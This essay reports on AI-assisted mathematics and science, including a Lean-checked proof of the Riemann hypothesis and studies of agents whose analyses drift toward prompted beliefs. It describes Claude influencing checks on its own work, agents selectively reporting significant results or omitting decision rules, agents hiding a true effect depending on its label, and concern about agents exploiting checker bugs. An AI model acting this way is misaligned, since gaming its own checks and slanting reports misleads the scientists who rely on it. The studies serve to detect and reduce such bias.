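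Alpöge steered the work towards combining two ideas that already worked in a simplified setting, and then towards the right counterpart for the real problem. This led to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would astonish other mathematicians.

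By then, the argument had moved into an area where he says he has little mastery. He paraphrased an AI-written summary to describe the parts in which Claude was the expert, and warned that it might make no sense. Schwartz couldn't have worked like this, because he relied on his knowledge of the physics to notice that the factorization formula was wrong.

An earlier attempt involved much less expert guidance. In August 2026, Anthropic employees asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, told it to "believe in yourself", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and improved a known bound related to the hypothesis. Claude and an employee produced a Lean version of the new result, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded,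 but that attempt also lasted weeks and could build on OpenAI's October result.

### What Lean settled in a day

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Every step of a proof must follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results according to fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and accepts or rejects the proof, however persuasive the explanation that comes with it.

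Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four checks:

1. The formal statement says what the Riemann hypothesis says. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output file.
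3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that found the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An assistant can't introduce an unproved assumption without adding to that list. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the check, but Lean's compiler and two kernels produced the result.

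A kernel is software and can contain bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding them, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) writes that he has never seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. Still, he supervised Claude in building a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory is consistent. De Moura (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026) describes the supervision as heavy. A few weeks later, the communities checked the Riemann proof with con-leche.

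Anthropic notes that people can take months or even years to understand a new result well enough to trust it. A mechanical check is far faster, but someone still has to supply a powerful computer. When a Lean expert tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks whatever theorem it receives, so someone still has to choose a problem worth solving. In early 2026, Schwartz thought that models lacked the "taste" to tell which directions were promising. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the Lean blog Xena, similarly told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask.

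Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that says "natural" instead of "positive" is false.

The table shows that version, the correct one, and an invented example in which someone tries to fix the mistake but types the wrong sign.

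| Condition on the natural numbers a, b and c | Can anyone prove in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for n ≥ 3? | Is it Fermat's theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ | No |
| All are greater than 0 | Yes, with a very long proof | Yes |
| a is less than 0 | Yes, almost immediately | No |

In Lean, the last version reads:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a < 0 → 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
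```

No natural number is less than 0, so there are no cases to check and the statement is automatically true. Lean would accept the proof, but it would have no bearing on Fermat's problem. People usually notice when a statement is too strong because nobody can prove it, but a statement that is too weak can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake.

A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be false if it didn't exclude the trivial zeros, such as −2, whose real parts aren't ½. If it excluded too many zeros, it would be easier to prove than the real hypothesis. But *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) presented a formal statement before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit Alpöge's argument.

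Other proofs that come with Lean code need more caution. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader told that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

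The mathematician who wrote a theorem is well placed to spot such a mismatch because they know what they meant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let mathematicians verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model, though they still have to read the formal statement.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

A mechanical check also lets one person supervise many more assistants. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) describes the human guidance as limited.

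A month later, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and that the work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

In both projects, people had already found the proof, so the agents had a route to follow. Lean could also tell each agent whether its part worked without anyone having to read it. Schwartz, by contrast, told Claude to do one task at a time and wait while he looked at the summary. He now typically has four or five projects running, but he still goes from one to another to check the output. (The 11 and 24 days are elapsed time, so they don't show how many hours people worked.)

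How much people still have to check depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line. The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. At 100 lines an hour, an expert would need about 56 hours to read them, roughly as long as Schwartz spent on his whole paper.

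When the Xena post appeared in November, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the classification would probably be false, and the agents couldn't have proved it. But the proof wouldn't expose a definition that made the theorem too weak.

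The definitions come from Tau Ceti, which Lean's website describes as a library in which people set the direction and AI systems write and review the code. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but the reviewers have to judge whether a definition matches the mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything hastily and badly would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

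### True, but nobody knows why

Lean settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but most mathematicians already believed it was. They hoped a proof would bring new ideas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Such ideas are hard to extract from 17 million lines of code. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Buzzard (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

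Alpöge released only the Lean code because he had no readable paper. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the 22 November version relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. A 76,000-line version of the Lean proof appeared on 25 November. It is less than half a percent of the original length, so most of the original code wasn't needed.

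The proof is therefore correct, but it doesn't yet give mathematicians everything they wanted. Alpöge intends to study the argument and write it up properly, which means much of the human work will come after the proof.

Bad writing is a bigger problem when people have to check the work. In August, Alpöge announced a result about six-dimensional spheres with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Anyone checking it by reading has to work out what each passage means before judging whether it is true.

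### Scores for other sciences

Few scientific questions can be stated and proved in Lean, but a scientist can sometimes rephrase a question so that a program can score proposed answers. For example, a mathematician who wants to know how many points can be chosen from a grid with no three in a line can ask for a set of such points. A program then checks every group of three and counts the points. A valid set of 50 proves that 50 is possible but doesn't rule out 51. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that Schwartz mentions, used this kind of scoring to make discoveries in combinatorics.

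Some physics calculations also allow strict tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a project on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The human authors calculated the cases with few gluons by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for any number of them. Another version of the model derived the same formula and wrote a proof in about 12 hours. The authors could then test it against a relation that builds the answer for many gluons from the answers for fewer. This relation was known long before the formula, so the model had no influence over the test.

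In Schwartz's project, Claude could influence the checks on its own work. It adjusted parameters to improve agreement with the simulation, which was an obvious measure of success, and it wrote the documents that were supposed to verify its formulas. It would be safer to keep the known coefficients in a file that Claude can't edit and have a separate program compare them with the new formula. This could expose invented coefficients, but only for corrections that someone has already calculated.

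Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". But much of science has no definite test. A program can confirm that an analysis includes every patient aged 50 or older, as the plan requires, but it can't confirm that 50 is the right cutoff. Schwartz points out that no amount of computing can reveal what is in a human cell without a measurement. A score for a new drug usually stands in for what the scientist cares about, such as whether patients recover, so a search for high scores will also find drugs that score well without helping patients.

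A scientist can test a score before relying on it by using it to grade an answer known to be bad. A curve drawn by hand through the simulated points would agree with the simulation perfectly, so agreement alone isn't evidence that the theory behind a curve is right. The same test works for formal statements. If an assistant proves Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, the formal statement of the theorem is almost certainly wrong.

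## Forking paths: when repeated refinement follows the scientist's beliefs

Lean can check a proof, but no program can determine which of several reasonable data analyses is right. A scientist who keeps refining an analysis can therefore stop at the version that gives the answer they expected. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (July 2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposing beliefs. The agents' first analyses hardly differed. After ten rounds of refinement, their reports favoured the beliefs in their prompts, and most passed review.

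No person guided these agents between rounds, so the study is only indirect evidence about what happens when a scientist corrects an assistant's drafts. Two other teams also gave agents a belief and found that it had little effect.

### Why one question allows many analyses

Several of these studies are about whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. A scientist with international survey data first has to decide what counts as support, which could be wanting the government to provide jobs, health care, housing or some combination of these. The scientist also has to decide whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or the rate at which people arrive (the flow), and then choose countries, survey years, control variables and a statistical model. Seven outcomes, two measures of immigration, three sets of countries, four sets of controls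 and three models already make 504 specifications.

Statisticians call this "researcher degrees of freedom", and scientists can use it without being dishonest. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compared it to a garden of forking paths. Even a scientist who runs a single analysis might have run a different one if the data had looked different.

The danger is easiest to calculate when there is nothing to find. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so a test of an effect that doesn't exist comes out significant 5% of the time. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is

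*1 − 0.95^k.*

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

A scientist who hopes for an effect in one direction can use only half of these false positives, but in ten tries they still have a 22% chance of getting at least one in that direction (1 − 0.975^10).

Real specifications aren't independent. Two regressions that differ by one control variable use nearly the same data on the same people, so usually either both results are significant or neither is. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.9, ten tries produce a false positive about 13% of the time, compared with 40% if the tests were independent. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code analysed the immigration question 20 times, and 35% of its models were identical to at least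 one other.

Correlation lowers the risk, but an agent that reads each result before choosing the next model can raise it again. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from an invented employment programme that had no effect on any of its 18 outcomes, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time. Someone willing to report any false positive would need about 15 independent tests to have a 54% chance of finding one, and 41 to have an 88% chance. The request for a compelling finding surely contributed, but scientists do make such requests.

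### Ten rounds with a belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou chose four questions on which human researchers have disagreed.

| Question | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for welfare? | About 152,000 survey respondents, 1985–2016 | It lowers support, or it doesn't and may raise it |
| Does coffee affect health? | A US health survey of adults, 2013–2023 | It does harm, or it does good |
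| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high-school students | It has an effect, or it has none |
| Is the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria related to body mass index? | 5,912 people in the American Gut Project | It is, or it isn't |

For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received the other, for a total of 160 runs. All used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt contained the belief in one short paragraph, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. No agent was told to look for a particular result.

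Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten models in each. From the second round on, it had access to all its earlier results and explained what it would change and why before fitting the next ten models. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

In the first round, the two sides' average results were almost the same on all four questions. The gap then widened over the rounds, which Miao and colleagues call exploration, and widened again when the agents chose what to report, which they call selection. Both contributed substantially on all four questions. As an invented example, if the gap is 0.001 in round one, 0.009 in round ten and 0.020 between the chosen models, exploration has added 0.008 and selection 0.011.

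On immigration, the final gap was 0.020. For every percentage point that immigrants added to a country's population, the pro-immigration agents' estimates of the change in welfare support were on average two percentage points higher than the other agents' estimates. The gap among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey data was 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs found much the same negative relation between immigration and support. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, and decided to adjust for them. That is a sensible objection, and a human reviewer might well have raised it. But it is also the kind of objection that people raise more readily against a result they don't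 like. (In this case it probably didn't help the agent much. Across all the models the agents ran, that adjustment made a negative result more likely.)

The choice between the stock and the flow of immigrants mattered most, though either measure is defensible. Models that used the flow tended to give positive results, while those that used the stock tended to give negative ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the flow as anti-immigration agents did.

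Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation with welfare support. The two groups of agents still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008. Shuffling can leave a relation by chance, but it would have been the same in both groups' data, so the agents' choices must have produced the gap.

The design can't show that refinement alone caused the growth. Every round opened with the reminder "Recall your perspective on this research question." The prompt also required 100 models and said that different controls can change the sign of a result. Running ten rounds without the reminders would show how much of the growth came from refinement and how much from repeating the belief.

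### The dispute over the human gap

The figure of 72% depends on a finding about human teams that other researchers reject. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed the work of 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had stated their views on immigration policy before they saw the data. Pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects of immigration on support for welfare than anti-immigration teams.

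Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but attribute them to a coding error. They say that the error removed 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those points are restored. Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is false and that their own conclusions need no correction.

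The dispute is itself about which specification to use. It doesn't affect the agents' gap of 0.020, which comes from a controlled experiment. If the human gap is really smaller, the agents showed a larger bias than the human teams rather than reproducing part of theirs. The agents' gap was already larger in terms of statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 are significant. The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

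### Why the reports passed review

OpenAI's Codex, an AI reviewer from a different company, checked each of the 160 reported analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of them, or 86%, and all the gaps above come from those 137. People with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed a sample of 40. Each analysis had three reviewers, and a majority passed 31 of the 40, or 78%. These reviewers didn't know that an AI had done the analyses or which belief it had started from.

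The pass rates have some weaknesses. Another AI agent had audited the analyses and repaired some statistical errors before the review. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other, and the pass rate averaged over individual reviewers was 69%. Still, the AI reviewer passed about as many reports from each side, so the disagreement between the sides doesn't seem to come from one making more mistakes.

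Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as one in a published paper. They could judge whether a competent researcher might defend it, but they couldn't see the other 99 models or ask why the agent had passed them over. However, an earlier version of the human study, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that peers gave lower ratings to the methods used by teams with strong views in either direction.

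One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. A scientist who dislikes the result can run it ten more times for about $17. Human analysts can also keep trying until they get a result they like, but each attempt takes them hours or days, which has probably limited how many they make.

### When a stated belief did little

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested beliefs and instructions separately. The paper first appeared in February 2026. Its agents worked on three questions:

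- whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin;
- whether AI assistance makes programmers slower;
- whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

Bertran and colleagues specified the quantity to estimate in the prompt and let the agents choose everything else. They used four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen series, and five versions of the prompt. They worded one version neutrally, described the hypothesis as probably false in another, and described it as true in a third. In the fourth, they asked for the strongest defensible evidence in favour. In the fifth, they demanded that evidence by any means and told the agent not to mention this in its report. An AI auditor read the full transcripts of the 4,946 runs and accepted 3,303 runs.

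Results varied even among the accepted runs, and on television news the estimates ranged from negative to positive. On the first two questions, different models given the same prompt often reached different verdicts. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the question, when models were told to find support for it than when they were told it was false. Telling them only that it was true, rather than false, made a modest difference.

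Alizadeh and colleagues found something similar on the immigration data. They told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates did not change. A direct instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis had a much larger effect on Claude Code, though only on its conclusions.

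| Study | What the prompt contained | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | One of two opposing beliefs, with a reminder in each of ten rounds | Reported effects of immigration differed by 0.020 |
| Bertran and colleagues | A statement that the hypothesis is false, or that it is true | Modest difference in support for the hypothesis |
| Bertran and colleagues | A demand for evidence in favour, compared with a statement that the hypothesis is false | Support rose by 34 to 66 points |
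| Alizadeh and colleagues | A belief that immigration reduces support | No detectable change in estimates; support for the hypothesis went from 2 to 5 of 20 Claude Code runs and from 3 to 4 of 20 Codex runs |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | An instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis | Little change in estimates; support went from 2 to 18 of 20 Claude Code runs and from 3 to 5 of 20 Codex runs |

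Several differences in design could explain why a belief affected Miao's agents so much more. They had to refine their work ten times and read a reminder each time, whereas Alizadeh's agents received the belief once and decided how many models to run. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, which should give a smaller difference. Finally, Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which leaves out the effect of choosing one to report.

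The prompts also differed in wording. Miao's described the agents as trusting their own judgment about which findings were most credible, while Bertran's prompt stating that the hypothesis was true also included an instruction to be transparent about the strength of the evidence. Nobody has run the same agents under both designs, so it is unclear which difference matters. The round-by-round results suggest that repetition does, since Miao's agents also showed almost no gap after one round.

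### Beliefs that nobody stated

An AI assistant's own bias can slant an analysis even when the scientist has no opinion. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The data were identical each time except for the exposure's label, which was alcohol, Covid-19 vaccination or an unnamed exposure. The exposure did raise the risk in these data.

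GLM-5.2 found harm in every run about alcohol but in only 12% of the runs about vaccination. The agents could hide the effect by adjusting for follow-up visits and medication, which came after the exposure and shouldn't have been in the model. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred a model with these variables in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccination runs. After fitting the correct model, it also ran more commands for vaccination, averaging 4.5 compared with 1.1 for alcohol.

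An agent might have good reasons to treat alcohol and vaccines differently. To test this, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and the same wrong adjustment made it look harmful. With this dataset, three of the four agents did more work after running the correct model when the exposure was labelled alcohol. They seem to have looked harder whenever the answer was unexpected. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more consistent, and its conclusions in the medical test hardly depended on the label, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

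Starting from what is already known can be reasonable. If a small study finds that vaccines cause throat cancer, a careful analyst should suspect the study. But a scientist who asks what a particular dataset shows wants an answer from the data, and an assistant that mixes in its own opinion without saying so makes that answer hard to interpret.

### Faithful to a hope

The shuffled immigration data contained no relation. Scientists on either side would still have received competent-looking reports that favored their view. They could have sent comments, received sensible revisions and approved a final report that matched their hopes but was wrong.

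What a scientist hopes to find isn't quite the same as what they intend. Every agent had instructions to analyse the data rigorously, and most scientists would say they want this. But the scientist also decides whether the output is what they wanted, and has little reason to object to a welcome result. Suppose the insurance economist expects poorer homeowners to spend a larger share of their income on premiums. The economist approves a draft that supports this expectation, but if the draft contradicts it, asks about the sample, the missing incomes and the homeowners who pay nothing. Each question may improve the analysis, but the economist asks them only when the result is unwelcome, so only unwelcome results get several chances to change.

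None of these experiments included such a scientist. Miao and colleagues name joint reporting by humans and AI as an important subject for future work. A real scientist might do better than the agents, since some people look for their own mistakes, or worse, since a scientist holds a perspective without having to be reminded of it.

### Settling the question and the plan first

One remedy is to fix the quantity to be estimated before the work begins. Miao and colleagues tried this on the immigration question by having every agent estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a combined score for welfare support. This removed the choice between stock and flow and the choice of outcome, but the estimates still differed between the two beliefs. The agents could still choose countries, years, controls and models. Deciding which records to leave out can be a useful way to steer an assistant, but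 it is also one of the forks.

More detail in the prompt helps, up to a point. In Yang's medical test, GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and vaccination differed by 88 percentage points. The difference fell to 72 when the prompt specified the total causal effect as the target, and to 54 when it also labelled the follow-up visits and medication as coming after the exposure. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from an earlier study of the red-card data. Although the agents could depart from it, their estimates clustered around the team's. This is a single case, but it suggests that a nearly complete specification leaves little room for belief to affect the results.

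Preregistration makes such a commitment public. Scientists register their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that experiments on AI agents need it because another run costs so little that searching through specifications can become routine and largely invisible. The same reasoning applies when the agent is the analyst. But if the data already exist, the scientist can have an agent try 100 models before registering anything.

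A plan also restrains an agent only if someone checks that the agent follows it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's written plans implied about 20 models per run, but it delivered an average of 53. Human teams also exceeded their plans, by a factor of 1.8. Extra models do no harm as robustness checks, but they give an agent more results to choose from.

The plan should include the rule for deciding whether the results support the hypothesis. A strict rule might require at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select favourable results, it mostly left such rules out rather than loosening them. Twelve of its 20 plans had no rule, and in at least ten of those runs it declared the hypothesis supported. In another run, it settled on a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates had the predicted sign.

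Complete preregistration would defeat most of the purpose of refinement, since scientists usually want to change something after seeing a draft. A compromise is for the scientist to refine the design before seeing the estimates, as in HLER, which requests approval of the identification strategy at that stage. Later changes can still go into the paper if the scientist labels them as made after seeing the results.

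Another compromise is to refine on one part of the data and test the final version once on the rest. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a procedure that includes such a test. If a result came from luck, it has only a 5% chance of being significant again in fresh data. But the test doesn't protect against a biased specification. An analysis that adjusts for the wrong variables will be wrong in both parts of the data, and the agreement between them will make it look reliable.

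### Keeping every round

Miao and colleagues could see the gap grow only because their software saved every model. The procedure in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* also records what the agent tried and limits where and how much it can search. Such a record lets a reader see whether a result was the only success in 100 attempts.

A full record of the analysis probably helps reviewers too. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which read everything the agents had done, rejected 53 to 57% of the runs with prompts that asked for favourable evidence and 21 to 23% of the others. Miao's AI reviewer, which saw only a summary of the final model, passed analyses for both beliefs at similar rates. The comparison is loose, because Bertran's agents had instructions to search aggressively, which gave the auditor more to find. Even among the runs the auditor accepted, those that sought support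 still found more of it.

A conversation's log records only that conversation. Starting a new one helps when instructions are scattered over many messages, but it leaves any disappointing result in the old log. Scientists need to keep both logs, along with their own comments. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts with the code and data.

Gunsilius and colleagues go beyond keeping a record and use the agent itself to correct the p-value. They run the same agent with the same prompt on many smaller samples of the data, and count how often it picks the same analysis again. If it picks that analysis more often when the p-value happens to be low, the choice depends on the result. The correction is

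*corrected p-value = reported p-value × selection multiplier,*

where the multiplier is the chance that the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is at least that low, divided by the chance that it picks it at all. A p-value of 0.03 with a multiplier of 2 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In simulations, this brought the rate of false positives down to near 5%.

The method assumes that the prompt doesn't depend on the data, so it doesn't apply when a scientist reads a draft and asks for changes. The scientist still remembers the first attempt, even if the agent starts again from the same point with no memory of it.

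### The m-value

The m-value, which Miao and colleagues introduce, can be applied to any finished result, whoever produced it. A p-value measures how unusual a result would be if there were no effect and the scientist repeated the same analysis on new data. The m-value (short for multiverse value) keeps the data and varies the analysis. It measures how unusual the reported result is among the acceptable analyses that someone could have run:

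*m = 2 × the smaller of two shares: analyses with a result at least as high, and analyses with a result at least as low.*

Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses of whether a training programme raises wages, and a scientist reports a rise of 6%. Four of the 200 analyses give 6% or more, and the rest give less. The smaller share is 4/200, or 0.02, and m is twice that, 0.04. If the scientist had reported 2%, and 70 of the analyses gave at least that much, m would be 0.70. A low m is a reason to ask how the scientist arrived at the analysis that gave 6%, though it doesn't make that estimate wrong.

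Miao and colleagues call their method for producing the 200 analyses the Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with different beliefs, and some with none, analyse the data and record every model. A reviewer agent removes the unacceptable models, and the rest form the comparison group. For immigration, 60 runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed review. Their z-statistics mostly lay between −5.3 and 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same dataset can find a significant effect in either direction.

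Miao and colleagues then compared 897 human analyses of the same question with this range. If people had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the significant human results. One anti-immigration team's analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which gives a tiny p-value, but its m-value was 0.03.

Miao and colleagues read the excess as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people analyse data differently from agents, because the m-value depends on which analyses the agents try. In the wage example, suppose the agents add 100 analyses that use hourly instead of monthly wages, and 20 of these give a rise of 6% or more. The share becomes 24/300, or 0.08, and m goes from 0.04 to 0.16. The same result from the scientist would no longer look unusual.

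About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced. Alizadeh and colleagues compared their agents' models with 342 human ones across 174 choices and found no identical pair. The agents also varied their choice of countries less than people did. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison group with Codex, and the new group agreed with the original on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. That is encouraging, but Claude Code's and Codex's models resemble each other more than either agent's resemble human ones, so both agents may miss the same kinds of analysis.

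Two-thirds of the runs in the comparison group also came from agents with a stated belief. Their searches may widen the range of results, which would make a scientist's one-sided search look more ordinary.

The m-value can also count against a correct analysis. In Yang's vaccination runs, 72% of GLM-5.2's preferred models included the variables that hid the effect. If most of the models in a comparison group made that mistake, a scientist who avoided it would get a low m-value.
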